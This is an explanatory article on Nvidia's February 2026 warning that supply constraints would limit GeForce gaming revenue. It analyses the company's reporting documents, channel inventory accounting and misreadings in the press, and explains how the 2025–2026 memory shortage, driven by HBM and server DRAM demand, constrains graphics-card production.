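# Nvidia's February 2026 warning on the supply of GeForce graphics cards

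## Background: Nvidia's gaming business and how it reports results

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs chips for computer graphics and artificial intelligence. Its gaming business sells GeForce chips, which produce the images on gaming PCs' screens. On 25 February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it expected "supply constraints" to hold back this business from that quarter onwards. Nvidia uses the phrase when it cannot get enough parts or manufacturing capacity to meet demand.

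### GPUs, graphics cards and GeForce

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Games need this because the computer has to work out the colour of millions of pixels dozens of times a second, and most of those pixels don't depend on one another. Neural networks, the software behind modern AI, need similar arithmetic, so Nvidia can sell GPUs to both gamers and AI laboratories. NVIDIA (2026) says in its annual report that it invented the GPU in 1999 and opened the chip to other kinds of work in 2006, when it introduced CUDA, a system for running general calculations on GPUs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, which its makers had trained on Nvidia GPUs, won a well-known image recognition contest.

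A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a GPU along with its memory chips, power supply parts and cooler. It plugs into a desktop PC. The memory holds the textures and shapes of the game and the image in progress, and the GPU can't do useful work without it. So a manufacturer with a pile of GPUs and no memory has no graphics cards to sell. Three memory terms come up again and again:

- DRAM is the working memory of computers, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make almost all of it.
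- GDDR7 is the type of DRAM on nearly all GeForce RTX 50 cards and on some professional and server cards.
- HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is DRAM in stacked layers, which Nvidia uses in its main AI data centre GPUs.

GeForce RTX 50 is Nvidia's range of gaming GPUs for desktops and laptops, launched in 2025. Its chip design is called Blackwell, a name Nvidia also uses for its AI data centre products of the same generation. The chips contain circuits for AI calculations, which games use to raise frame rates. Some people who don't play games buy the cards to run AI models at home.

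NVIDIA's "gaming revenue" covers more than graphics cards. It includes GeForce GPUs for desktops and laptops, the cloud gaming service GeForce NOW, and chips and development work for game consoles. A good quarter for consoles could therefore partly hide a fall in the number of cards on sale. NVIDIA also reports a segment called Graphics, which differs from gaming because it includes GPUs for professional workstations. In fiscal 2026, Graphics revenue was $22.5 billion and gaming revenue was $16.0 billion, so confusing the two would overstate the gaming business by about 40%.

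### From the factory to the buyer

Nvidia designs GPUs but owns no chip factories. The foundries TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers. Nvidia buys memory from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors to assemble, test and package its products. Most desktop GPUs then go to board partners (Nvidia's filings call them add-in board manufacturers), such as Asus and MSI, which build graphics cards and sell them under their own brands through distributors and shops. Laptop makers also buy GPUs for their machines.

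Nvidia has had to wait more than 12 months for some supplies, and it often places orders that it cannot cancel. Its customers can generally cancel or delay their orders with little notice and no penalty. Nvidia therefore has to estimate demand well in advance, and if its estimate is too low, it may not be able to make up the shortfall for several quarters.

The next point is about accounting, and it matters a lot for reading gaming results. Nvidia books revenue when control of a product passes to its direct customer, which for a gaming GPU usually means a board partner, distributor or PC maker. It does not wait for a gamer to buy the card. Finished products that distributors, board partners and shops hold but have not yet sold to users are called channel inventory, and it changes according to a simple sum:

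closing channel inventory = opening channel inventory + Nvidia's shipments − sales to users

In a simplified, invented example, shops sell 100,000 cards every quarter, Nvidia earns $400 on each GPU it ships, and each GPU becomes a card immediately.

| | Autumn quarter | Winter quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cards in the channel at the start | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Nvidia's shipments | 120,000 | 80,000 |
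| Shop sales | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cards in the channel at the end | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Nvidia's revenue | $48 million | $32 million |

Nvidia's revenue drops by a third even though gamers buy as many cards as before, because partners stocked up in the autumn and run down the extra stock in the winter.

But every number in the table would be the same if the partners had wanted 120,000 GPUs again in the winter and Nvidia had only had enough parts for 80,000. An outsider can't tell from revenue alone whether partners ordered less or Nvidia couldn't deliver enough, and so needs other evidence, such as shop prices, stock levels or the company's own explanation.

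The example also shows why a shortage can take time to reach the shops. If Nvidia kept shipping only 80,000 cards a quarter and shops kept selling 100,000, the 50,000 cards in the channel would fall to 30,000 after one quarter and 10,000 after two. Shops would run short in the following quarter, when they would have only 90,000 cards to sell. In practice, some models would sell out much earlier, and sellers might raise prices before stock ran out.

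### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 was mostly calendar 2025. This often causes confusion. For example, Club386's *Nvidia warns of “very tight” supply, as gaming GPU revenue slumps* uses "Q4 2026" for the quarter that ran from 27 October 2025 to 25 January 2026. That is correct in Nvidia's calendar, but a reader who saw the phrase alone would probably think of autumn 2026.

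| Nvidia's quarter | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | 28 July 2025 | 26 October 2025 |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | 27 October 2025 | 25 January 2026 |
| First quarter, fiscal 2027 | 26 January 2026 | 26 April 2026 |
| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | 27 April 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
| Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | 27 July 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2027 | 26 October 2026 | 31 January 2027 |

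Nvidia usually reports results about a month after a quarter ends. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026) page, for instance, lists 26 August as the reporting date for the quarter that ended on 26 July. So when Nvidia talked about "Q1" on 25 February 2026, that quarter was already a month old, and managers had some idea of how it was going.

The last quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so the same weekly sales would produce nearly 8% more revenue for the quarter.

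A sequential change, labeled Q/Q in Nvidia's tables, is the change from the previous quarter. A year-on-year change, or Y/Y, is the change from the same quarter a year earlier. Revenue can rise on one measure and fall on the other. NVIDIA (2023) reported gaming revenue of $1.83 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2023, up 16% sequentially and down 46% year on year. Business had started to recover from a slump but was still far below its old level. The gaming revenue reported in February 2026 was down sequentially and up year on year.

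Nvidia's desktop gaming products usually bring in more revenue in the second half of its fiscal year, so a change from the previous quarter partly reflects the season. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier mostly removes this effect, but it can mislead if the earlier quarter was unusual, for example because partners were clearing out old models before a launch.

### What Nvidia publishes on a results day

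For its February 2026 report, Nvidia scheduled the release of results for about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, with written commentary immediately afterwards and a conference call at 2 p.m. (NVIDIA, 2026). This gave analysts roughly 40 minutes to read before the call.

The press release gives the headline numbers, the forecast for the next quarter and a list of news from each business. It also quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive. In the February release, his quotation was entirely about AI computing, and it was followed by 18 bullet points on data centres and four on gaming (NVIDIA, 2026).

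Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, provides a written commentary that is drier and, for gaming, more useful. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* has a table of revenue by market, with sequential and year-on-year changes, and gives a brief reason for each market's change. Its numerical revenue forecast covers only the company as a whole, so investors had to take any outlook for GeForce from the wording. Nvidia files the release and the commentary with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, as attachments to NVIDIA's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2026), which Kress signs.

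The analysts' call comes next. Someone from investor relations (Toshiya Hari in February) reads the legal cautions, Kress delivers prepared remarks, and then Kress and Huang answer questions. Anyone can listen, but only financial analysts and institutional investors may ask questions, which probably helps explain why gaming gets so little time. PC Gamer's *We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming in Q1* describes Kress as giving gaming a small segment of the opening remarks.

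Nvidia promises a replay of each earnings call only until the next quarter's call. After that, people mostly rely on transcripts, which contain mistakes. AllMind's *NVDA Q4 2022 Earnings Call*, for example, lists a new graphics chip as the "RTX 3050 GPO". Nvidia's written documents are safer for exact wording.

US-listed companies must file an annual report, called Form 10-K, and a shorter Form 10-Q for each of the other three quarters. The 10-K describes the business, sets out the risks at length and contains the full accounts. The company writes it as "we", without attributing statements to individuals, and its officers sign it. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the accounts in the annual report, whereas the figures in the press release were unaudited. The audit opinion covers the financial statements and the controls behind them, but not management's predictions.

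Kress's commentary, the call and the annual report all contain the gaming warning in slightly different words, so it matters which one a news story quotes.

The warning is also what US securities law calls a forward-looking statement, meaning a statement about what a company expects rather than what has already happened. The law gives companies some protection from lawsuits if such statements turn out wrong, provided they label them and explain what could go differently, which is why every results document includes paragraphs of cautions. According to AllMind's *Q4 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call* (2026), investor relations said that all statements were made "as of today, February 25, 2026", and that Nvidia had no obligation to update them except where the law required it. So if Nvidia says nothing more about a shortage for a while, that doesn't show whether the shortage has ended.

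### How gaming became a small part of Nvidia

Gaming was Nvidia's largest business for most of the company's history. Data centre revenue first passed gaming revenue in the quarter reported in August 2020, though Smith (2020) still called gaming the company's "traditional cornerstone" in *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings*. Gaming later regained the lead and was still narrowly ahead in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2022, with revenue of $3.42 billion against $3.26 billion for data centres, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

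| Fiscal year | Gaming revenue | Total revenue | Gaming's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | $26.9 billion | 46% |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $27.0 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $130.5 billion | 9% |
| 2026 | $16.0 billion | $215.9 billion | 7% |

Gaming had a record year in fiscal 2026, but its share of Nvidia's revenue fell because data centre revenue had grown faster, to $193.7 billion, about twelve times gaming revenue.

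## What Nvidia reported and said on 25 February 2026

On 25 February 2026, Nvidia reported gaming revenue of $3,727 million for the quarter that had ended a month earlier. This was 13% less than in the previous quarter and 47% more than a year before. Gaming revenue for all of fiscal 2026 was $16,042 million, up 41%.

### Gaming's share of revenue

| Period | Gaming revenue | Total revenue | Gaming's share |
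|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | $3,727 million | $68,127 million | 5.5% |
| Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | $4,265 million | $57,006 million | 7.5% |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2025 | $2,544 million | $39,331 million | 6.5% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $16,042 million | $215,938 million | 7.4% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $11,350 million | $130,497 million | 8.7% |

Gaming's share of revenue fell by two percentage points in three months, mostly because the rest of the company grew. If gaming revenue had stayed at $4,265 million, its share would still have dropped to about 6.2%. Data centre revenue rose by $11.1 billion between the two quarters, about three times gaming revenue in the later quarter.

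A much higher figure for the year comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report*, which has gaming GPUs at 11.45% of revenue in its headline. The article gives $22.201 billion as Nvidia's sales of graphics products in fiscal 2026. That is exactly what remains after subtracting data centre revenue from the total:

$215,938 million − $193,737 million = $22,201 million

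The remainder consists of gaming ($16,042 million), professional visualization ($3,191 million), automotive ($2,349 million) and sales to PC makers and other customers ($619 million). It therefore includes Nvidia's computers for cars, which aren't ordinarily considered graphics products. Dividing the remainder by total revenue gives 10.3%. The 11.45% figure probably came from dividing it by data centre revenue instead, which gives 11.459%, and dropping the last digit. The headline then replaced "graphics" with "gaming GPUs", and the resulting figure is about one and a half times gaming's true share of total revenue, 7.4%.

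### The warning, document by document

Nvidia gave the warning several times within about an hour and a half. All times below are US Eastern. The annual report's time comes from NVIDIA's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), and the press release and call times are the scheduled ones.

| Document or statement | Time | On the supply of gaming products |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | About 4:20 p.m. | No warning in the gaming section |
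| Kress's written commentary | Just after the release | "a headwind to Gaming in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and beyond" |
| Annual report (10-K) | 4:42 p.m. | Almost the same sentence, in two places |
| Kress's prepared remarks | Call began at 5 p.m. | "the headwind to gaming in Q1 and beyond" |
| Kress's answer to an analyst | More than half an hour into the call | "for a couple quarters, it is going to be very tight" |

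A headwind is anything that holds back a company's revenue or profit. Kress's written commentary names "supply constraints" as the headwind but doesn't specify which part was short, how many cards Nvidia would be unable to make or how much revenue it would lose.

Investors could not have worked out the size of the gaming shortage from Nvidia's revenue forecast. The company expected total revenue of $78.0 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, plus or minus 2%, or $1.56 billion. Gaming revenue could therefore have fallen by about 40% from its fourth-quarter level without that drop alone moving total revenue from the middle of the range to below the bottom.

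Nvidia's press release gave the same revenue figures and the same reason for the 13% fall in gaming revenue from the previous quarter, then listed some new gaming technology. It did not mention that Nvidia expected a shortage.

The annual report includes the warning in its section on risks and again in its review of the year. NVIDIA wrote "we expect" in the warning, while most of the risk section uses the "may" or "could" that companies usually use for risks. The wording shows that the shortage was already part of its plans for the year.

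Just before this sentence in the risks, Nvidia says that it keeps increasing its purchases of supply and capacity to match its demand projections and the growing complexity of its data centre products. Its supply commitments were growing, but it did not say how much of them was for gaming. The two sentences therefore don't establish that Nvidia was buying more parts for gaming cards and still couldn't get enough, though a reader could easily take them that way.

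According to the official transcript, NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress attributed the 47% rise over the year to strong demand for Blackwell products and "improved supply". Before warning about supply, she said that end-user demand was still strong and that channel inventory was "healthy". "Healthy" has no exact definition, but here it normally means that partners and shops have neither far too much stock nor far too little.

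The spoken version has "the headwind" where the written one has "a headwind". Taken literally, "the" would make supply the only thing holding gaming back, or at least the main one. I wouldn't

 build anything on one small word, because transcripts contain slips. This one has Kress giving a tax rate for the year of between 7% and 19%, while her written commentary has 17% to 19%.

Twelve analysts asked questions, and only Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research asked about gaming. After a question about data centre growth, Rasgon said "I understand the memory issues and everything else" and asked whether gaming could still grow in fiscal 2027 or whether memory would put it under more pressure. To grow, gaming revenue had to exceed the previous year's $16,042 million. That required an average of slightly more than $4.0 billion a quarter, about 8% above gaming revenue in the quarter Nvidia had just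 reported.

Kress replied that Nvidia would love to have more supply but expected it to be "very tight" for a couple of quarters. She said there might be a chance of growth compared with fiscal 2026 if things improved by the end of the year, but it was too early to know. She promised to come back to the subject.

### How long Nvidia expected the shortage to last

Kress's answer contains the only timeframe Nvidia gave for gaming that day, and it is imprecise. "A couple quarters" most naturally means the quarter then under way and the next one, which would take the tight period to 26 July 2026. If she was counting from the following quarter, it would run to 25 October. Tom's Hardware took the first reading and suggested that GeForce sales might be lower than a year earlier in both quarters, but this was its own inference, since Kress gave no forecast for gaming revenue.

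The phrase "and beyond" sets no end date, so it could describe a shortage of six months or three years. Kress's remark about the end of the year was conditional, and she did not say that supply would improve by then. She also didn't say whether she meant the calendar year or Nvidia's financial year, which end only a month apart.

The phrase "for years to come", which some popular versions of Nvidia's warning use to describe the shortage, does not appear in the call transcript or in the gaming passages of the written commentary and annual report. Other remarks Kress made on the call may have contributed to the idea. She said that she expected tight supply of Nvidia's "advanced architectures" to persist, that the company had secured inventory and capacity further ahead than usual, and that its supply arrangements covered shipments into calendar 2027. She was talking about the company as a whole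 or its data centre products, and did not give these remarks as a forecast for GeForce.

### Who said "memory", and other misreadings

Rasgon used the word "memory" twice in the question about gaming. Kress answered with the word "supply" and neither confirmed nor rejected the premise. She used "memory" only once on the call, a moment after the gaming warning, when she described a workstation product with 72 gigabytes of memory. Many people nevertheless remember the event as Nvidia warning that a memory shortage would limit gaming cards.

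Another analyst, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research, asked Jensen Huang whether Nvidia had innovations in memory consumption that would help protect its profit margins. Huang talked about improving the performance of each generation of products and didn't mention memory. Nvidia's executives hadn't taken up the subject when an analyst first raised it, either.

The annual report has more about memory, but it doesn't connect a memory shortage with gaming. NVIDIA names its three memory suppliers and says it may buy memory directly, whereas its suppliers obtain most other raw materials. It also lists among its production risks the small number of memory manufacturers and their concentration in a few places. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the part of the report that reviews the year, mentions memory only as a cost.

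The closest passage is a general warning that Nvidia can't sell some products if other companies fail to provide the parts needed to finish them. This would apply to a graphics card without memory chips, but Nvidia gives the example while discussing data centres and doesn't mention memory or gaming there.

It is still reasonable to think that Kress had memory in mind. Rasgon treated the memory problem as common knowledge, and if the real difficulty had been something else, such as a lack of wafers, Kress could easily have said so. But this is an inference from her not objecting. Nvidia warned of supply constraints, and Rasgon attributed them to memory.

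Tom's Hardware also misattributed Kress's answer to Huang. In the transcript, Rasgon addresses the question to "Colette", and Kress begins her reply by thanking "Stacy". Huang didn't discuss gaming on the call. The mistake matters a little because a statement from the chief executive sounds like a decision about the company's direction, whereas this was the finance chief's spoken reply to the second half of a question.

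Nvidia issued the warning on 25 February 2026. It had scheduled the call for 10 p.m. in London, which was 6 a.m. on 26 February in Taipei. Many stories therefore carry the later date, which is when they were published.

### Why gaming revenue fell by 13%

Nvidia's explanation for the fall from $4,265 million to $3,727 million was that "channel inventory naturally moderated following a season of strong holiday demand", meaning that partners and shops had stocked up for Christmas and then let their stocks come down. The other possible explanation is that Nvidia was already short of parts and couldn't ship as many GPUs as its partners wanted. Some coverage encouraged this reading by presenting the fall and the warning together. Club386, for example, mentioned both "very tight" supply and slumping gaming revenue in its headline.

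Tom's Hardware agreed with Nvidia and called the fall "in line with seasonal trends". Gaming revenue doesn't always fall in the fourth quarter, though. It rose in fiscal 2023, but Nvidia was then recovering from a slump, so that year is a poor guide to a normal season.

Kress mentioned "improved supply" when discussing growth over the whole year, so the remark doesn't show whether supply got better or worse between October 2025 and January 2026.

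Nvidia's desktop gaming products usually do better in the second half of its fiscal year, but in fiscal 2026 total gaming revenue was slightly lower in the second half, at $7,992 million, than in the first, at $8,050 million (the year's total minus the last two quarters). A shortage could explain this, but so could the launch and expansion of Nvidia's Blackwell gaming range during the year, since partners stocking the new cards would have raised revenue early on. The total also includes laptops, consoles and cloud gaming, so it doesn't directly show whether desktop products followed their usual pattern.

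Nvidia's explanation requires only a modest change in partners' stocks. A simple estimate assumes that all gaming revenue came from products sold through the channel and that users bought the same amount in each quarter, about $3,996 million at Nvidia's prices. Partners would then have added $269 million of stock in the autumn and used it up in the winter. Each change is about 7% of a quarter's shipments, which is quite believable for a holiday season.

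Stronger holiday sales would have left partners with less stock. If users bought $4,000 million of products in the autumn quarter and 10% more in the winter quarter, partners would have added $265 million of stock and then used up $673 million, leaving them with $408 million less than they had in July. That could still be a healthy level if they had started with too much, but outsiders can't check whether they had, because Nvidia didn't publish the level of channel inventory.

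The fall in channel inventory also doesn't confirm Nvidia's explanation, because inventory could have fallen in the same way during a shortage. We have only Nvidia's word that it fell "naturally".

The case for an early shortage rests mainly on timing and incentives. Nvidia's supply problems can build up over many months, and it would be odd if this one had begun exactly on 26 January, the first day of the new quarter. Partners who expected supply to become "very tight" would also have had good reason to hold on to stock or order more, especially as demand was strong, rather than let their stocks run down.

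However, Kress described inventory as healthy after the fall, and Nvidia applied its supply warning only to the future. Nvidia would also have taken a considerable legal risk if it had blamed inventory for a fall that it knew came from a shortage. According to its annual report, it is defending a lawsuit from shareholders who accuse it of misleading them about channel inventory and cryptocurrency miners' demand for GPUs in 2017 and 2018.

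Nvidia's explanation probably accounts for most of the 13% fall, and a shortage may have added to it towards the end of the quarter. The fall alone is poor evidence that gaming cards were already scarce.

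## Why a memory shortage limits the number of graphics cards

Kress didn't mention memory when she warned about gaming supply, but Nvidia had already done so that month. On 6 February 2026, TrendForce News' *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia was cutting production of RTX 50 GPUs because memory was short. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company was still shipping all GeForce products and was working with suppliers to get as much memory as possible. The reply suggests that Nvidia was short of memory, which makes it much more likely that Kress had memory in mind, though the spokesperson gave no figures.

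### From the wafer to the finished card

A DRAM factory takes roughly three months to build hundreds of identical memory circuits on a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer. The maker then cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies, packages them as chips and tests whether they run at full speed. Finally, an assembly plant solders the memory and the GPU onto the same circuit board.

The scarcest part sets the plant's output. If everything except GPUs and memory is plentiful, the sum is:

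finished cards = the smaller of (GPUs) and (memory chips ÷ chips per card)

An RTX 5080 needs eight memory chips. A board partner with 10,000 GPUs and 72,000 memory chips can therefore build only 9,000 cards. It can't use the other 1,000 GPUs, or any more it buys, until it gets more memory chips.

The partner can't finish the last 1,000 cards with seven chips each, either. A GPU spreads its data over all its memory chips and reads from them at the same time, which is how it gets data quickly enough to draw a game. With seven chips, an RTX 5080 would have 14 GB of memory instead of 16 GB and lose an eighth of its memory speed. Nvidia has sold a card with a chip missing before. The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 had 11 memory chips, although its GPU design had room for 12. But Nvidia planned that card as a separate product with its own name and firmware, and a partner that runs out of chips can't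 create such a product on its own.

### How many chips each card needs

Each GDDR7 chip normally exchanges data with the GPU over 32 lines. Nvidia's specifications give the total number of lines as the "memory interface width", so dividing the width by 32 usually gives the number of chips. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit interface, so it has 16 chips. The table covers the desktop cards as Nvidia launched them in 2025, with 2 GB in every chip.

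| Desktop card | Memory | Interface width | Memory chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 512 bits | 16 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB GDDR7 | 256 bits | 8 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB GDDR7 | 256 bits | 8 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB GDDR7 | 192 bits | 6 |
| RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 16 GB GDDR7 | 128 bits | 8 |
| RTX 5060 Ti (8 GB) | 8 GB GDDR7 | 128 bits | 4 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB GDDR7 | 128 bits | 4 |
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB GDDR6 | 128 bits | 4 |

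In the 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti, two memory chips share each set of 32 data lines, instead of the usual one chip per set. The card has the same GPU as the 8 GB version but uses as much memory as two 8 GB cards.

A million GDDR7 chips are enough for 62,500 RTX 5090s, 125,000 RTX 5080s or 250,000 RTX 5060s. How many cards a memory shortage prevents therefore depends a lot on which models Nvidia and its partners build, and making fewer 16 GB cards is an obvious way to save memory. Club386 mentioned low availability of several 16 GB models in its story on the February results. This is consistent with such cuts, though buyers' preference for cards with more memory could also have caused it.

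Some products, such as the laptop version of the RTX 5090, use denser 3 GB memory chips. A card needs fewer of them, but each one takes up more of the wafer, so silicon use doesn't fall in proportion to the number of chips.

### Why another type of memory won't do

A GPU with memory circuits designed only for GDDR7 can't exchange data with chips of the previous type, GDDR6. GDDR7 sends data using three voltage levels, while GDDR6 uses two, and Nvidia fixes the design of these circuits before the GPU goes into production. The two types of memory chip also have different electrical contacts, so a card manufacturer switching to GDDR6 would need a new circuit board in addition to a different GPU.

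HBM is even less suitable as a replacement. It sits in the same package as the GPU and needs more than a thousand data lines for each stack, so a card maker can't simply solder it to a graphics card. The DDR5 memory in ordinary PCs is too slow. An RTX 5080 can move 960 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, while a typical gaming PC with two channels of DDR5-6000 can move 96.

Nvidia can design a GPU to work with two types of memory if it plans ahead. It did so at the bottom of the range, where the desktop RTX 5050 uses GDDR6 and the laptop version uses GDDR7. By late 2026, however, GDDR6 was becoming a poor alternative to GDDR7. In *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, the Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) reported on a forecast by TrendForce, a research firm that tracks memory prices. TrendForce found that PC brands were considering GDDR6 again to save money, while memory makers kept cutting GDDR6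 production and were gradually leaving the market.

### How HBM and server memory take capacity from GDDR7

GDDR7, HBM and DDR5 all store data in the same basic type of cell, and memory makers can produce them with much of the same equipment. Once Samsung uses a wafer for one type, it can't use it for another. Switching takes time because new wafers take months to pass through the factory and HBM requires additional equipment for stacking. Even changes within server memory can be difficult. According to 蘇, makers tried to supply more low-capacity server modules in late 2026 but still couldn't meet demand, partly because they lacked components and capacity for packaging and testing.

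HBM needs a lot of wafer area for the amount of data it holds. Manufacturers stack about a dozen dies and join them with vertical connections through the silicon, which take up space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of being made correctly, only about 89% of the stacks would work (0.99 multiplied by itself 12 times).

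Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, described the difference in December 2025 as a "three-to-one trade ratio with DDR5", according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki on the memory market. S&P Global (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's figure was "more than three times" the wafer capacity per bit of conventional DRAM, and rising.

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a week, and each can hold either three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM.

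| Wafers moved to HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total memory |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 10 | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| 20 | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| 30 | 210 | 30 | 240 |

Moving 20 wafers cuts the supply of ordinary DRAM by 20% and the total by 13%, even though the factory processes as many wafers as before. If the ratio rose to four to one, the same move would cut the total by 15%.

Each of Nvidia's biggest AI GPUs carries 288 GB of HBM. At Micron's three-to-one ratio, making that HBM takes as much wafer capacity as making 864 GB of DDR5, enough memory for 54 RTX 5080s. The true number of cards is lower because the RTX 5080 uses GDDR7, which needs somewhat more wafer area per bit than DDR5.

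HBM is only part of the cause. TrendForce's October forecast, as 蘇 reported it, attributes the limited output of GDDR7 to makers using their advanced production lines for server DRAM and similar products. A maker that switches from GDDR7 to server DDR5 loses little total output, but the switch leaves fewer wafers for graphics card memory.

Ordinary server memory had also become extremely profitable. *美光电话会*, 鲍's account of Micron's results call on 30 September 2026, reports Mehrotra as saying that much higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap in gross margin between HBM and conventional DRAM. Higher HBM prices could narrow that gap only if HBM had the lower margin. Anyone who wanted more GDDR7 in 2026 therefore had to compete with buyers of ordinary server memory as well as AI chip companies.

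### How the shortage developed

Memory buyers still had more bargaining power than makers in May 2025. Nvidia was then the first to open talks with the three big makers about 2026 supply, and it got early HBM prices well below those of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Bargaining power shifted to the makers in the third quarter, when demand for AI servers exceeded expectations and cloud companies began stockpiling DDR5. Micron raised its estimate of 2025 growth in server unit sales from 10% to the high teens. Makers plan production well ahead, so they could not easily meet the extra demand.

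TrendForce forecasts the contract prices that large buyers negotiate with memory makers, not retail prices. The quarters below are calendar quarters, which differ from Nvidia's fiscal quarters.

| Quarter | TrendForce's forecast for conventional DRAM, compared with the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Up 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Up 90–95% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | A larger rise than in the third quarter |
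| Third quarter of 2026 | Up 13–18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Up 10–15% |

The first two forecasts come from SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) and EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*. The entry for the second quarter has no figure because it is inferred from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), which describes price rises as slowing to 13–18%. The other four forecasts alone imply a price between 3.4 and 4 times that of the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia issued its gaming warning in the middle of the quarter in which TrendForce expected prices to almost double.

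Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated that global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

In July, TrendForce found that demand for GDDR7 graphics memory was weaker than expected, because Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card hadn't led to the anticipated orders and laptop shipments were down. The price of GDDR7 still rose along with the rest of DRAM, because memory makers were moving capacity to other products, which kept supply tight. By October, AI chips were driving demand for GDDR7, according to 蘇. Neither forecast has a separate percentage for GDDR7, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide to what a card's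 memory cost.

Memory makers had also sold much of their output in advance. By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026, as Mehrotra said in AllMind's *Q1 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. By the end of September 2026, customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, according to 鲍, and most negotiations were already about 2028. Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements, some running to 2031, under which customers must pay whether or not they take the memory. Customers had backed the agreements with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

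A buyer without such an agreement has to compete for the remaining memory, and may not get more when another buyer cuts its orders. Some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases of server DRAM in late 2026, but North American cloud companies took much of the freed supply, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

The most alarming estimate from the autumn appears in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), which reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. The estimate more likely refers to what smaller buyers without long-term agreements could get than to total production, because a drop that large in production would be hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's small increase in shipments or Micron's long list of commitments.

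### Why new factories take years

All three makers are responding to these prices by building more factories. A DRAM factory needs a very large cleanroom, where filters keep dust away from the wafers, and machines that suppliers may take a year or more to deliver. Engineers then install hundreds of machines and tune them until enough of the chips work. Customers test the chips before ordering in volume. After the first wafers come out, a factory needs many more months to reach full output.

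Memory makers also lost billions of dollars in 2023, when demand fell after they had expanded for the pandemic boom. The new long-term agreements reduce the risk of expanding again because customers have to pay even if they no longer want the memory.

In December 2025, Micron moved up the date for the first wafers from its new Idaho factory to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). In July 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that new factories for all three makers were coming online. Micron planned to spend about $25 billion on factories and equipment in the first half of its fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, with most of the increase going into construction. 鲍 describes this spending as an attempt to ease shortages in 2028 and later.

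Forecasts for the end of the shortage differ. Mehrotra expected supply to be much tighter in Micron's fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in fiscal 2026, and could not see when it would catch up with demand, even with the cleanrooms the industry planned to add. Micron's fiscal 2028 runs until about the end of August 2028. GeekRadar reported that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if server companies cut their orders sharply and used up their stocks.

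TrendForce had become more cautious about demand in late 2026. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) that the firm's reasons include possible changes in Nvidia's financing for smaller cloud companies and possible changes in US policy that could slow data centre construction.

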